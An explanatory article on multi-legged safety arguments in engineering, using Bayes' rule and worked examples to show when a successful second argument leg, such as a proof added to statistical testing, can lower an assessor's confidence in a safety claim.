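# Whether Adding a Second Argument Leg Can Lower Confidence in a Safety Claim

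## Safety claims, argument legs and confidence

In safety engineering, a multi-legged argument supports one conclusion about a system by two or more separate routes, such as statistical testing and mathematical proof. Engineers and regulators want a second argument because they expect two to justify more confidence than one. But can a second argument succeed, and count in the system's favour when taken alone, yet leave a careful assessor less confident than the first argument did by itself?

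Adding a second argument leg can, in theory, lower confidence in a safety claim. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found examples in a probability model of testing combined with proof, but they took no position on whether the effect would occur when experts judge real systems. It arises under particular conditions, roughly when the two arguments share a weakness, so that both would probably succeed even if the system were unsafe. The problem comes from software for nuclear reactors, defence equipment and air traffic control, and is now relevant to the most advanced AI models, whose safety cases also combine several arguments.

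### A protection system and two arguments for it

A safety claim is the statement that a safety argument supports. The standard example in this literature is the claim that a protection system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 1 in 1,000. A protection system is equipment that does nothing until something goes wrong in a plant and must then act, for instance by shutting down a reactor. Each such occasion is called a demand, and the pfd is the chance that the system fails to act when one occurs.

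An argument leg is a line of support that could back the claim on its own. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) treats a leg as evidence and assumptions that together support the claim at a certain level of confidence. Littlewood and Wright add the reasoning that connects them. Both papers use the same pair of legs.

The testing leg is statistical. Engineers put the system through 4,603 simulated demands and see no failures. A system with a pfd of exactly 1 in 1,000 would get through that many demands without failure just under 1% of the time, and a worse system less often, hence the usual figure of 99% confidence. (Littlewood and Wright use 4,602, which applies if the assessor starts by treating every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely.) The result assumes that the simulated demands match those the system will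 meet in service, in kind and frequency, and that they are statistically independent. It also assumes that the oracle, which decides whether each test result is a pass or a failure, is right. The oracle may be a person, a second program or a table of expected outputs. If it accepts wrong outputs, a long run without recorded failures is little evidence that the system is reliable.

The verification leg is a mathematical proof that the program implements its specification, the formal statement of what the system should do. If the proof is sound and the specification correctly states what the engineers need, the software contains no faults, or at least none of the kind the proof covers, and its pfd is certain to be below 1 in 1,000. The leg is vulnerable to errors in the specification, because a program can perfectly implement a specification that is wrong.

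### Confidence, doubt and the limits of one leg

Confidence is the probability that an assessor gives to the claim being true, and doubt is one minus confidence. The pfd is also a probability, so "99% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000" contains two probabilities. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, separate uncertainty about how the system will behave from uncertainty in the assessment itself. The pfd expresses uncertainty about behaviour, and confidence expresses uncertainty in the assessment. Confidence is subjective in the Bayesian sense that it is a particular person's degree of belief, such as that of a regulator who has to decide whether to accept the system. Two competent assessors can reach different figures from the same tests because they started from different beliefs.

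A single leg supports many claims, with lower confidence in the stricter ones. To compare arguments, Littlewood and Wright keep the claim fixed and look only at how much confidence each argument produces in it.

Assumption doubt is the probability that an assumption on which a leg rests is false. Bloomfield and Littlewood show how it enters the sum. Write *a* for the doubt that would remain if the assumptions of the testing leg were certainly true, and *p* for the assumption doubt. If the assessor takes the worst case, in which the claim is false whenever the assumptions are, then

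doubt ≤ *a*(1 − *p*) + *p*

If *a* is 0.01, as it is after 4,603 demands without a failure, and *p* is also 0.01, the bound is about 0.02. An assessor who is 99% sure of the assumptions therefore has about twice the doubt of one who is certain of them. More testing can push *a* towards zero but does not change *p*, so past a certain point extra demands barely lower the bound. For the verification leg, *a* is already zero, and all the remaining doubt is about the specification.

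The main reason for wanting a second leg is that it can partly make up for a weakness in the first. An assessor who distrusts the specification may take some comfort from a long operational test, provided that the oracle judges the results against the engineering requirements and not against the same specification. Conversely, where a test long enough to support the claim is impracticable, extensive static analysis (examining the program's code without running it) can make up for some of the missing test evidence.

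### Two-legged arguments in regulation

One early case is the software in the Primary Protection System of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. The argument about its probability of failure on demand (pfd) had two legs. As Bloomfield and Littlewood describe the pattern, one leg used indirect evidence, such as the quality of the design process, and the other used direct evidence from static analysis and operational testing of the finished system.

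The Ministry of Defence's *Def Stan 00-55* (1997), a UK standard for safety-related software in defence equipment, pairs proof with statistical testing. It replaced an interim version of 1991. Bloomfield and Bishop (2010), in *Safety and Assurance Cases*, call it the first standard to explicitly require a software safety case, a requirement their firm, Adelard, drafted. A safety case is the documented evidence and argument that a system is adequately safe for a given use in a given environment. The ministry later merged the standard into Def Stan 00-56, and 00-55 became obsolete in April 2005, although Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, reports that it remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards.

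The Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates aviation in the UK, drafted its own rules for air traffic equipment software in 1998, under the name SW01. Under these rules, the primary leg may be long and complex, while the secondary leg is deliberately simple and serves only to compensate for serious weaknesses in the primary one. Bloomfield and Littlewood mention a further variant in which both legs use exactly the same evidence and differ only in who analyses it, with two teams working without communicating. Evidently the industry had no settled view of what makes two legs different enough.

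UK nuclear regulation still uses two argument legs. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), tells the regulator's inspectors to look for both. The first is "production excellence", a demonstration of quality at every stage from the initial specification to the commissioned system. The second is "independent confidence building", a thorough examination of the finished product by people independent of the supplier, preferably using different methods. The guide's 2008 issue already used the phrase "multi-legged procedure".

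These two legs do not correspond exactly to testing and proof. Statistical testing, which ONR highly recommends, can belong to either leg. Supporting a pfd of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. ONR thinks 1 in 10,000 is the lowest pfd that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. A stronger case on one leg may reduce what inspectors expect of the other, but both have to be sound.

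Safety assurance is expensive. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a safety-critical system on the Paris RER railway, with about 20,000 lines of code, that took 100 person-years to assure. Littlewood and Wright therefore ask whether a fixed budget would be better spent on a proof and a test or on one larger test. Nobody could answer with much authority, because the use of two legs had developed without a formal theory of how much confidence the second adds.

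### The analogy with redundant channels

The practice drew on an analogy with hardware. Designers of protection systems often install two channels that work on different principles, such as one that monitors temperature and one that monitors pressure, and connect them so that either can trigger the shutdown. Engineers call this a 1-out-of-2 system. It fails on a demand only if both channels fail. Those demands are a subset of the ones on which the better channel fails, so the pair is never less reliable than the better channel alone, as long as the channels do not interfere with each other. If the two channels tend to fail together, the benefit shrinks, possibly to nothing, but it cannot become negative.

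Bloomfield and Littlewood applied this idea to arguments. Suppose an assessor rejects a claim whenever either leg fails. The assessor then accepts a false claim only if both legs succeed, so the chance of accepting one should be lower than with a single leg. This is right as far as it goes. As with the hardware, the situations in which the claim is false and both legs succeed are a subset of those in which the claim is false and the testing leg succeeds.

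Confidence in the claim depends on how likely it is to be false *given* that both legs have succeeded. Littlewood and Wright distinguish this from the chance that a randomly chosen system is both unsafe and accepted. Suppose a large number of systems go through the assessment. Adding a second leg can only reduce the number of unsafe systems that are accepted, but it can also reduce the number of safe ones. If it stops a larger proportion of the safe ones than of the unsafe ones, the unsafe share of the accepted systems goes up. The guarantee that holds for redundant channels does not cover that share.

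A sensible leg used alone would not stop safe systems at a higher rate than unsafe ones. It might do so as a second leg, because the systems that reach it have already passed the first, and the two legs may have more in common than their methods suggest. Littlewood and Wright expect an assessor who doubts the specification to doubt the oracle as well. Bloomfield and Littlewood explain more generally that if the tests turned out not to reflect operational use, that would suggest that the engineers did not understand the system well, and the same poor understanding could have led to flaws in the specification.

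### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the exact change in confidence that a result should produce. It is simplest in terms of odds. Confidence of 80% in a claim is the same as odds of 4 to 1 in its favour, and when a result comes in,

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of that result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

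For example, an assessor is 80% confident in a claim, and the system passes a test that it would pass with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.3 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1, and confidence rises to 12/13, or about 92%. For a given starting confidence, the result depends only on this ratio. If the system were also 90% likely to pass when the claim was false, the ratio would be 1 and the pass would not change confidence. A leg is supportive if its success, taken alone, raises confidence, which means its likelihood ratio is above 1.

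When the second leg's result arrives, the assessor applies the same rule again, starting from 12 to 1. The two probabilities in the ratio must be those for a system that has already passed the test, and these may differ from the probabilities for the second leg on its own.

### Second legs that fail and second legs that succeed

A second leg often lowers confidence because it fails, as one would expect. Continuing the example, suppose a system has passed the test, and an attempt at proof would then fail with probability 0.1 if the claim were true and 0.7 if it were false. If the attempt fails, the likelihood ratio is 1/7, so the odds drop from 12:1 to 12:7 and confidence falls from 92% to 63%.

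If the independent checks find a significant number of faults, the regulator, ONR, regards the argument for the system as weaker. It expects the operator to correct the errors and also to review the production process to establish that similar errors have not arisen elsewhere. A single failure in testing, if it is of a type that the proof had ruled out, refutes the verification leg completely. The testing leg may survive, since Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that one failure alongside 6,635 failure-free demands still supports a pfd below 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence. The system might still be rejected, because according to Littlewood and Wright the UK nuclear industry would find a failure in such a test unacceptable whatever the statistical result.

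Confidence in a safety claim can, puzzlingly, fall even when the tests have run without a failure and a supportive proof has succeeded. A proof is supportive if its success would make an assessor who had seen no other evidence more confident. Littlewood and Wright call this pair of results the ideal observation case. They build their analysis around it because, in some safety-critical industries, no other outcome would allow a system into service.

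## Simple formulas for combining two legs, and what they assume

Several published formulas for combining two argument legs cannot produce a loss of confidence, whatever numbers an assessor enters, while others produce one almost automatically. In both cases, the result depends mainly on the structure of the formula and little on the evidence.

### Bounds built on assumption doubt

For a single leg, the worst-case bound on doubt is *a*(1 − *p*) + *p*, where *a* is the doubt that the evidence leaves and *p* is the assumption doubt. If both are 0.1, the bound is 0.19, which means confidence of at least 81%. (Doubts this large are only for illustration.)

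Now add a second statistical leg with the same *a* and *p* but its own assumptions, and write *r* for the probability that both sets of assumptions are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood suppose that a leg with false assumptions simply drops out and leaves the other to stand alone. So if at least one set of assumptions is true, doubt is at most *a*. If both are false, they again treat the claim as false. Therefore

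doubt ≤ *a*(1 − *r*) + *r*

With *r* = 0.05, the bound is 0.145 and confidence rises from 81% to 85.5%. If the two sets of assumptions were independent, *r* would be 0.01 and confidence would rise to 89.1%. If they always failed together, *r* would be 0.1 and confidence would stay at 81%.

Confidence cannot exceed 90% here, because the formula adds no extra confidence when both legs are valid. Bloomfield and Littlewood also try the opposite extreme, in which two valid legs make the claim certain. If the assumptions are independent, this gives 97.2% confidence, though they call the approach "perhaps unrealistically optimistic".

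Testing combined with proof does better. If the specification is correct, a successful proof leaves no doubt at all, so only the cases with a wrong specification matter. In those cases doubt is at most *a* if the testing assumptions are true, and 1 if they are false. With both assumption doubts at 0.1 and independent of each other, the bound is

0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.019

and confidence is 98.1%, compared with 81% for testing alone and 90% for proof alone. If the testing assumptions were false whenever the specification was wrong, confidence would be 90%, the same as for the proof alone.

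Whenever both sets of assumptions are false, the first set is false, so *r* cannot be larger than *p*, and the bound for two legs cannot be higher than the bound for one. The same reasoning applies to redundant channels, with failed hardware in place of false assumptions.

### Doubt about assumptions before and after the evidence

These formulas rule out a fall in confidence because they use the wrong probabilities for the assumptions. To find the doubt that remains after a successful test, an assessor should weight each case by its probability *given that success*, but Bloomfield and Littlewood use the probabilities from before anyone has seen the evidence.

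The difference matters because a success is also evidence about the assumptions. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the oracle is lax and accepts every output. A lax oracle is certain to report a run without failures. If the oracle is sound, the assessor gives such a run a probability of 50%. Once the run has happened, the probability of a lax oracle is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.18

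and with 0.18 in place of *p*, the single-leg formula gives confidence of about 74%. The original 81% was therefore not a guaranteed minimum.

Evidence can also reduce doubt about an assumption. For example, a long test without failures can reassure an assessor who doubts the specification. Bloomfield and Littlewood leave this effect out of their formulas too, and list the interaction between evidence and assumptions as future work.

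An assessor could try to repair the formulas by estimating *p* and *r* after the results are in. But *p* would then be the doubt about the first leg's assumptions given that leg's success, while *r* would be the probability that both sets of assumptions are false given that both legs succeeded. The rule that *r* cannot exceed *p* holds only when both figures rest on the same information. Suppose *p* is 10% after the first leg succeeds, and *r* is 12% after the second also succeeds. The two-legged formula then gives 79.2%, which is below the one-legged result of 81%.

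This example shows that a second success is not guaranteed to be harmless. However, a higher bound on doubt does not prove that doubt itself has risen, and an exact calculation would be needed to determine whether a supportive leg could push *r* to 12%.

### Legs that only remove concerns

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) instead use Assurance 2.0, their method for building and checking safety cases. Assessors first examine the argument's logic and search for objections to it, and only then attach numbers.

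Their example is a claim that a program contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging routines that a fault might activate. One leg uses testing and the other uses static analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby define a concern as a specific scenario in which the claim is false. Each leg eliminates some concerns, and the pair eliminates every concern that either leg covers:

confidence from both = confidence from A + confidence from B − overlap

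The formula subtracts the overlap so that nothing counts twice. If the legs are independent, the overlap is the product of the two confidences, and the formula simplifies so that the combined doubt is the product of the two doubts. For example, if testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%, the doubts are 5% and 10%. Their product is 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

When an assessor cannot justify independence, Bloomfield and Rushby offer a cautious alternative based on the Fréchet bounds, which limit the probability of a combination of events when the relationship between them is unknown. Two legs together then give at least as much confidence as the stronger leg alone, which is 95% here. The choice of formula matters most when both legs are weak. Two legs at 49% each give 74% under independence, but without that assumption the true figure could be anywhere from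 49% to 98%.

Neither formula can represent a fall in confidence, because in both of them a second leg can only eliminate more concerns. Under Bayes' rule confidence can fall, because a success that makes some scenarios less probable makes the others more probable, including any in which the claim is false but both legs would have succeeded.

The product of doubts can also show a gain in confidence when the evidence has produced none. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident before looking at any evidence, and neither leg changes this. Confidence is 80% after either leg alone, so each doubt is 20% and their product is 4%. The formula therefore gives 96% confidence, because it counts the assessor's starting confidence twice.

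### A fall produced by the scoring

A step in an Assurance 2.0 argument can carry a side condition, which must be true for the step to be sound. For this pair of legs, the condition is that they are adequately diverse and independent. If the assessor is 90% confident of that, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply their 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%. They comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the condition is low, but 89.5% is lower than the figure for either leg alone.

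The evidence has not become any weaker. Multiplying by 90% gives the argument no credit at all in the 10% of cases where the legs are not diverse. Yet the testing leg still exists in those cases, and by Bloomfield and Rushby's own cautious formula the pair is still worth at least 95%. Counting both possibilities gives

0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% = 99.05%

So on these figures, doubt about diversity should cost the assessor about half a percentage point, not ten.

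A fair comparison must also account for the conditions on a single leg. In another example, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply an assessor's 80% confidence in a single supporting claim, 90% in its side condition and 95% in the inference to get 68.4%. Testing alone might also depend on a condition, such as whether the engineers measured coverage on the code that runs. If the assessor were only 90% sure of that, testing alone would score 85.5%, and adding static analysis would raise the score. The pair scores lower than testing alone only if confidence in that condition is above about 94%. If the original 95% already accounts for every such condition, adding static analysis does lower the score, but only because the formula multiplies the confidences.

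### Multiplying the confidence in subclaims

An earlier version of Assurance 2.0 multiplied the confidence in all the subclaims that support a claim. This is correct when the claim requires every subclaim to be true and the subclaims are independent. Each uncertain subclaim then lowers the total because it adds another way for the argument to be wrong. A more cautious version adds up the doubts in the subclaims and doesn't require independence.

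Two legs at 95% and 90% confidence combine to 85.5% by multiplication and 85% by adding doubts. Both figures estimate the probability that testing and static analysis would both be right about the code, but the claim only needs the code to be free of the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby still require both legs to pass the logical check, but they no longer recommend either calculation for general use. For three subclaims at 90%, 85% and 80%, they get 55% by adding doubts, 61.2% by multiplication and 99.7% by the product of doubts. The choice of formula largely determines the result, so an assessor needs to consider how the subclaims relate to one another before choosing one.

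*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the two older calculations to an argument about cyber misuse of a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most advanced general-purpose models. Overall, this is an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. Developers cannot test a model on types of attack that nobody has thought of yet, so one part of the argument relies on monitoring after release. The claim in that part is that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days.

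Three subclaims support this:

- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within another five days.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false.

Barrett and colleagues assumed confidence of 48%, 81% and 56% in these subclaims. The figures are illustrative, not measured from a real system. After including one more side condition, they got about 20% by multiplying the confidences. Adding up the doubts instead gave a negative confidence, which they rounded up to zero. They also calculated that, to reach 95% for this part of the argument, each of its seven components, counting side conditions, would need confidence of about 99.3%. They expect that to be extremely difficult, and the full safety case is much larger.

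They also observe that adding any uncertain claim lowers the total, so a more thorough safety case tends to get a lower score. This resembles the effect that Littlewood and Wright found, but it has a different cause. If the system's safety already depended on an unstated assumption, the earlier score was too high, and writing the assumption down exposes a doubt that existed before.

Bloomfield and Rushby later concluded that multiplication is the right method for this example. Detection, revision and removal form a chain in which each subclaim is conditional on the previous step succeeding, and the developer needs all three. Multiplying the confidence in these three subclaims alone gives 21.8%. Adding a link to such a chain lowers confidence, but a second leg differs from a link because the claim can be true even if that leg fails. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several diverse arguments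 for the same claim might raise the total. They also warn that treating the three functions as independent could be a mistake, because they may share a budget, a team and research findings.

### Noisy-OR and subjective logic

Other methods let assessors record how strongly each piece of evidence supports a claim. One of the most common is noisy-OR, a version of the logical "or" in which each input may count only partly. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, give the formula

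confidence = 1 − (1 − *k*)(1 − *x*₁*v*₁)(1 − *x*₂*v*₂)…

where *x* is confidence in a piece of evidence, *v* is how strongly it would support the claim, and *k* is confidence in the claim apart from this evidence. They use it for a proof and a set of tests. The proof would settle the matter if it were correct, but no expert has checked it, so confidence in it is 50%. Confidence that the engineers ran and recorded the tests correctly is 90%, but the tests get a strength of only 17%, because they cannot cover everything the algorithm might do. If *k* is zero, the proof alone gives 50%, and adding the tests raises this to about 58%.

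Noisy-OR cannot represent a fall in confidence, because each new piece of evidence multiplies the remaining doubt by a number between 0 and 1. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, use the same rule for tests and formal verification. With full-strength links, 75% confidence from one and 50% from the other combine to 87.5%, because the remaining doubt is 25% × 50% = 12.5%. They also set disbelief to zero throughout, so evidence can fail to support the claim but can never count against it.

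A shared weakness can still lower the score if someone discovers it and revises the inputs. Hobbs and colleagues built a safety case for an example train control system, with 42 pieces of evidence, and wrote a program to look for suspicious patterns. It flagged a 29-page report that one reviewer had approved in under three hours. The same reviewer had approved almost all the verification reports, and doubting her approvals cut confidence in the main claim by 67.68%. Safety cases are usually structured as trees, which don't show such connections between separate branches. The drop came from the discovery about the reviewer, and a successful second leg would not have caused it.

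Subjective logic is more flexible because it separates disbelief from uncertainty. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, represent an opinion about a claim by belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. When an assessor can count *r* pieces of evidence for the claim and *s* against (*r* here has nothing to do with the earlier *r*), the expected probability that the claim is true is

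(*r* + *aW*) / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

where *a* is now the starting probability, often 0.5, and *W*, usually 2, sets how quickly evidence outweighs it. Eight favourable pieces and none against give 90%. A weaker leg with three favourable pieces gives 80%, which is well above the starting 50%, so it is supportive.

Whether the weaker leg raises or lowers total confidence depends on how the assessor combines the two. For independent evidence, Herd and colleagues use cumulative fusion, which in effect adds the counts, giving 11 favourable pieces and 92% confidence. For dependent evidence, they use averaging fusion, which in effect averages the counts, giving 5.5 pieces and 87% confidence. So subjective logic can represent a fall from 90% to 87% even though both legs succeeded and neither contains evidence against the claim.

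This fall also comes from the scoring. Averaging lowers the total whenever the second leg is weaker than the first, whether or not both would probably have succeeded if the claim were false. A legitimate reason for averaging is to avoid counting the same evidence twice, but such overlap only justifies giving the second leg little or no credit, not taking credit away from the first.

Another difficulty is that Herd and colleagues treat two opinions as independent if they rest on separate bodies of evidence. A test log and a mathematical proof would normally qualify, so an assessor would use cumulative fusion and confidence would rise. But one misunderstanding of the requirements could have corrupted both the test oracle and the specification used in the proof. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that real arguments often violate independence, for example when several metrics use the same dataset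 or AI model, but leave a systematic treatment to future work.

For legs with complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, which links uncertain quantities through tables of conditional probabilities. They cite Littlewood and Wright's model of testing and proof as an example. In a small network of their own, the program and the oracle both depend on the specification. Using made-up figures, they give the oracle a 95% chance of being correct if the specification is correct and a 2% chance if it is wrong. With a network structured this way, an assessor can revise doubts about the specification and the oracle together as each result comes in.

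## The exact condition under which a successful second leg lowers confidence

After a system has passed the first leg, passing the second lowers confidence that it is safe exactly when, among systems that have passed the first leg, unsafe ones are more likely than safe ones to pass the second.

This follows directly from Bayes' rule. Write *C* for "the claim is true", *A* for "the first leg succeeds" and *B* for "the second leg succeeds", and read P(*B* | *C*, *A*) as the probability of *B* given both *C* and *A*. Then

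odds of *C* after both successes = odds of *C* after *A* × P(*B* | *C*, *A*) / P(*B* | not-*C*, *A*)

Confidence falls when this likelihood ratio is below 1. The rule holds for any two pieces of evidence, as long as the first has not already made the assessor certain.

Whether the second leg is supportive depends instead on P(*B* | *C*) and P(*B* | not-*C*), which cover all the systems, including those the first leg would have rejected. If the first leg rejects most of the unsafe systems, and those would also have failed the second, the few unsafe systems left may be ones that would pass almost anything. A leg that is supportive on its own can therefore lower confidence when it is added to the first.

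### An example with four possible states

The figures below are invented. The claim is that the system's pfd is below 1 in 1,000. For simplicity, each state determines the result of both legs.

| Possible state | Probability | Tests | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | 2% | pass | succeeds |
| Imperfect system, within target | 78% | pass | fails |
| Bad system, sound checks | 19.9% | fail | fails |
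| Bad system, specification and oracle both wrong | 0.1% | pass | succeeds |

A system that is imperfect but within target has a few faults, too rare to show up in the tests. The proof fails because the program does not match its specification exactly. In the last state, the same misunderstanding of the requirements affects both the specification and the oracle, so neither the proof nor the tests catch the program's errors. This is a shared failure case, meaning a possible state in which the claim is false but both legs are likely to succeed.

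After each result, an assessor keeps only the states that fit it. The confidence is then the share of those states' total probability that belongs to safe systems.

| Successes so far | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% + 78% | 80% |
| Tests only | 80 / 80.1 | 99.9% |
| Proof only | 2 / 2.1 | 95.2% |
| Tests and proof | 2 / 2.1 | 95.2% |

Both legs are supportive, since each alone raises confidence well above 80%. Yet adding the proof to the tests lowers confidence from 99.9% to 95.2%, making doubt about 38 times as large.

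Passing the tests changes the proof's likelihood ratio. Before any tests, the proof would succeed for 2.5% of safe systems (2 out of 80) and 0.5% of unsafe ones (0.1 out of 20), a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of the claim. After the tests, it would still succeed for 2.5% of safe systems, because all of them passed. But the only unsafe systems left are those with both a wrong specification and a wrong oracle, and the proof would succeed for every one of them. The ratio is now 1/40, so a successful proof lowers the odds in favour of the claim from 800:1 to 20:1. An assessor who wrongly reused the original ratio of 5 would raise them to 4,000:1.

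With these numbers, a successful proof raises confidence after the tests only if the proof has less than a 2.5% chance of succeeding in the shared failure case. For instance, if a wrong specification usually produced contradictions that defeated the proof, and the proof succeeded only 1% of the time, confidence after both legs would be 99.95%.

The threshold is so low because safe systems rarely pass the proof. If half of all safe systems were perfect, the threshold would be 50%, and confidence would fall only from 99.88% to 99.75% even if the proof always succeeded in the shared failure case. Confidence can fall by a large amount only if most safe systems would fail the second leg.

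### Rival explanations for a success

The probability of the shared failure case starts at 0.1%, rises to 0.12% after the tests, and reaches 4.8% once the proof has also succeeded. The proof raises it without revealing any error in the specification, because it rules out imperfect systems that still meet the target, which were by far the most common reason for passing the tests. The remaining possibilities are a perfect system and a shared mistake.

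People who work with Bayesian networks call this "explaining away." When a result has two possible causes, evidence for one makes the other less probable. A system might pass its tests because it is reliable or because the oracle is wrong, so anything that makes the assessor more suspicious of the oracle weakens the tests as evidence of reliability. The successful proof raises that suspicion indirectly, by making a wrong specification more probable. In this example, a wrong specification always comes with a wrong oracle.

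Littlewood and Wright describe such "rival explanations" even for a single leg, when a very long test produces no failures. Which explanation gains more support depends on the assessor's prior beliefs, especially about whether a poor oracle and a poor system tend to occur together.

A little algebra separates the effect of the second leg from the effect of the connection between the legs. Define the association between the legs as the probability that both succeed, divided by what that probability would be if they were independent. Then

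ratio after the first success = second leg's ratio on its own × association if the claim is true / association if it is false

In the example, the association is 1 if the claim is true. If the claim is false, each leg succeeds with probability 0.5%, so under independence both would succeed with probability 0.0025%. Both actually succeed with probability 0.5%, which is 200 times as high, so the association is 200. The ratio is therefore 5 × 1/200, or 1 to 40, as before.

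A successful second leg that is correlated with the first lowers confidence only when the association between the legs is stronger among unsafe systems than among safe ones, by a factor larger than the second leg's own likelihood ratio. Philosophers of science use a related measure called focused correlation, which compares the association between pieces of evidence given the hypothesis with their association overall. Earlier results linked this measure to the strength of confirmation, and *Focused Correlation, Confirmation, and the Jigsaw Puzzle of Variable Evidence* (Schlosshauer and Wheeler, 2011) extended them to evidence of unequal relevance.

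### When success is certain if the claim is true

A second success cannot lower confidence if it is certain whenever the claim is true. In that case P(*B* | *C*, *A*) is 1. No probability is larger than 1, so the likelihood ratio cannot be below 1.

Testing has this property for a claim of perfection (a pfd of exactly zero) if the oracle never reports a false failure, because a perfect system then passes every test. Littlewood and Wright used this to prove that, in their model, tests without failures never reduce confidence in perfection, whether they come alone or after a successful proof, even if that proof was not supportive.

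When the claim is that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000, its truth no longer guarantees success in testing. A system with a pfd of 1 in 2,000 satisfies the claim but would get through 4,602 demands without failure only about 10% of the time. A successful proof is even less certain, because a system can easily meet the target and still contain faults.

The same result can raise confidence in one claim while lowering confidence in a weaker claim that the first implies. In the four-state example, an assessor who has seen only the tests is 2.5% confident that the system is perfect and 99.9% confident that its pfd is below 1 in 1,000. After a successful proof, both figures are 95.2%. They are equal because the proof rules out every system that is safe but imperfect.

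### When the legs are independent

Independence also rules out a fall, provided that it holds in the right form. Suppose that if the claim is true, the result of one leg does not affect the probability of the other, and that the same is true if the claim is false. The first success can then be left out of both probabilities:

P(*B* | *C*, *A*) / P(*B* | not-*C*, *A*) = P(*B* | *C*) / P(*B* | not-*C*)

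The right-hand side is the second leg's likelihood ratio on its own, which is above 1 if the leg is supportive. If both legs are supportive, the same reasoning applies with the legs in either order, so the pair gives more confidence than either leg alone. Under these conditions an assessor may also multiply the two ratios.

"The claim is false" usually covers many different systems. Suppose that half of unsafe systems are slightly unsafe and pass each leg 50% of the time, while the other half are very unsafe and pass each leg 10% of the time. Suppose also that the legs are independent within each kind. An unsafe system then has a 30% chance of passing the second leg. But if it has already passed the first, the chance that it is only slightly unsafe is five in six, and its chance of passing the second rises to 43%. The legs are therefore dependent given that the claim is false, even though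 neither influences the other and they share no mistake.

Littlewood and Wright point out that testing and verification may be dependent for a system whose pfd is known only to be above 1 in 1,000, even though their model assumes the two are independent once the exact pfd and the correctness of the specification are known.

Losing independence in this way weakens the second leg but does not necessarily make it lower confidence. If safe systems pass each leg 90% of the time, the second leg's likelihood ratio drops from 3 to about 2.1, so passing it still raises confidence.

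Suppose the legs are independent given the exact state of the system and its checks. A safe system's chance of passing the second leg is then an average over the safe states, and likewise for an unsafe system. The first leg's result changes only the weights in these averages. If every safe state gives at least as good a chance of passing as every unsafe state, no change of weights can make the unsafe average higher than the safe one.

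Confidence can therefore fall only if some unsafe state is more likely to pass the second leg than some safe state is. In the four-state example, a bad system with a wrong specification always passes the proof, while an imperfect system that meets the target never does.

### Why a failure would have raised confidence

If success on the second leg would lower confidence, failure must raise it. Current confidence is always the average of the two possible later values, weighted by how likely each result is:

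P(*C* | *A*) = P(*B* | *A*) × P(*C* | *A*, *B*) + P(not-*B* | *A*) × P(*C* | *A*, not-*B*)

If one of the later values is below the average, the other has to be above it. In the example, a system that has passed its tests has a 2.6% chance of passing the proof, which would bring confidence to 95.2%. It has a 97.4% chance of failing the proof, which would bring confidence to 100%. The weighted average is 99.9%, the assessor's confidence before the proof result.

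In this example, a failed proof after successful tests counterintuitively makes it certain that the system is safe, because every unsafe system that passes the tests would also pass the proof. Confidence reaches exactly 100% only because the example is simplified. Suppose that 0.1% of all systems, previously counted as bad with sound checks, are instead bad with a wrong oracle but a correct specification. These systems would pass the tests and fail the proof. Confidence would still rise after a failed proof, as the averaging rule requires, but only from 99.75% to 99.87%.

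Most engineers would expect a failed proof to lower their confidence. If they are right, a successful proof would raise it. An assessor cannot consistently expect confidence to fall whether the proof succeeds or fails, because that expectation would already be a reason to be less confident.

Attempting the proof is still rational even though success would lower confidence, because skipping it does not make any system safer. Given a million systems in the proportions of the original table, a regulator who relies on the tests alone would accept the 801,000 that pass, including 1,000 bad ones.

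Proof attempts would fail for 780,000 of the 801,000 systems, all of them safe, and succeed for the other 21,000, which include every bad one. A regulator who requires 99% confidence could accept the first group and have someone independent review the specifications for the second. A regulator who insists on success in both legs would accept only the 21,000, rejecting 780,000 safe systems without excluding any bad ones.

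In general, free information cannot make the expected outcome of a decision worse, since the decision-maker can ignore it and act as before. A real proof costs money, so it may not be worth attempting. But once a developer has the result, leaving it out would mislead the regulator, who would be 99.9% confident in the system when the developer was only 95.2% confident.

### Two confirming facts that jointly disconfirm

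The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described this possibility in *Logical Foundations of Probability* in 1950, before anyone applied it to safety arguments. Salmon's *Confirmation and Relevance* (1975) retells Carnap's example of a chess tournament with ten players, each equally likely to win.

| | Local | From out of town |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | 1 man, 2 women | 2 men |
| Senior | 2 men | 3 women |

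The hypothesis that a man wins has an initial probability of 1/2. Learning that the winner is local raises it to 3/5, because three of the five local players are men. Learning that the winner is a junior also raises it to 3/5. But learning that the winner is both local and a junior lowers it to 1/3.

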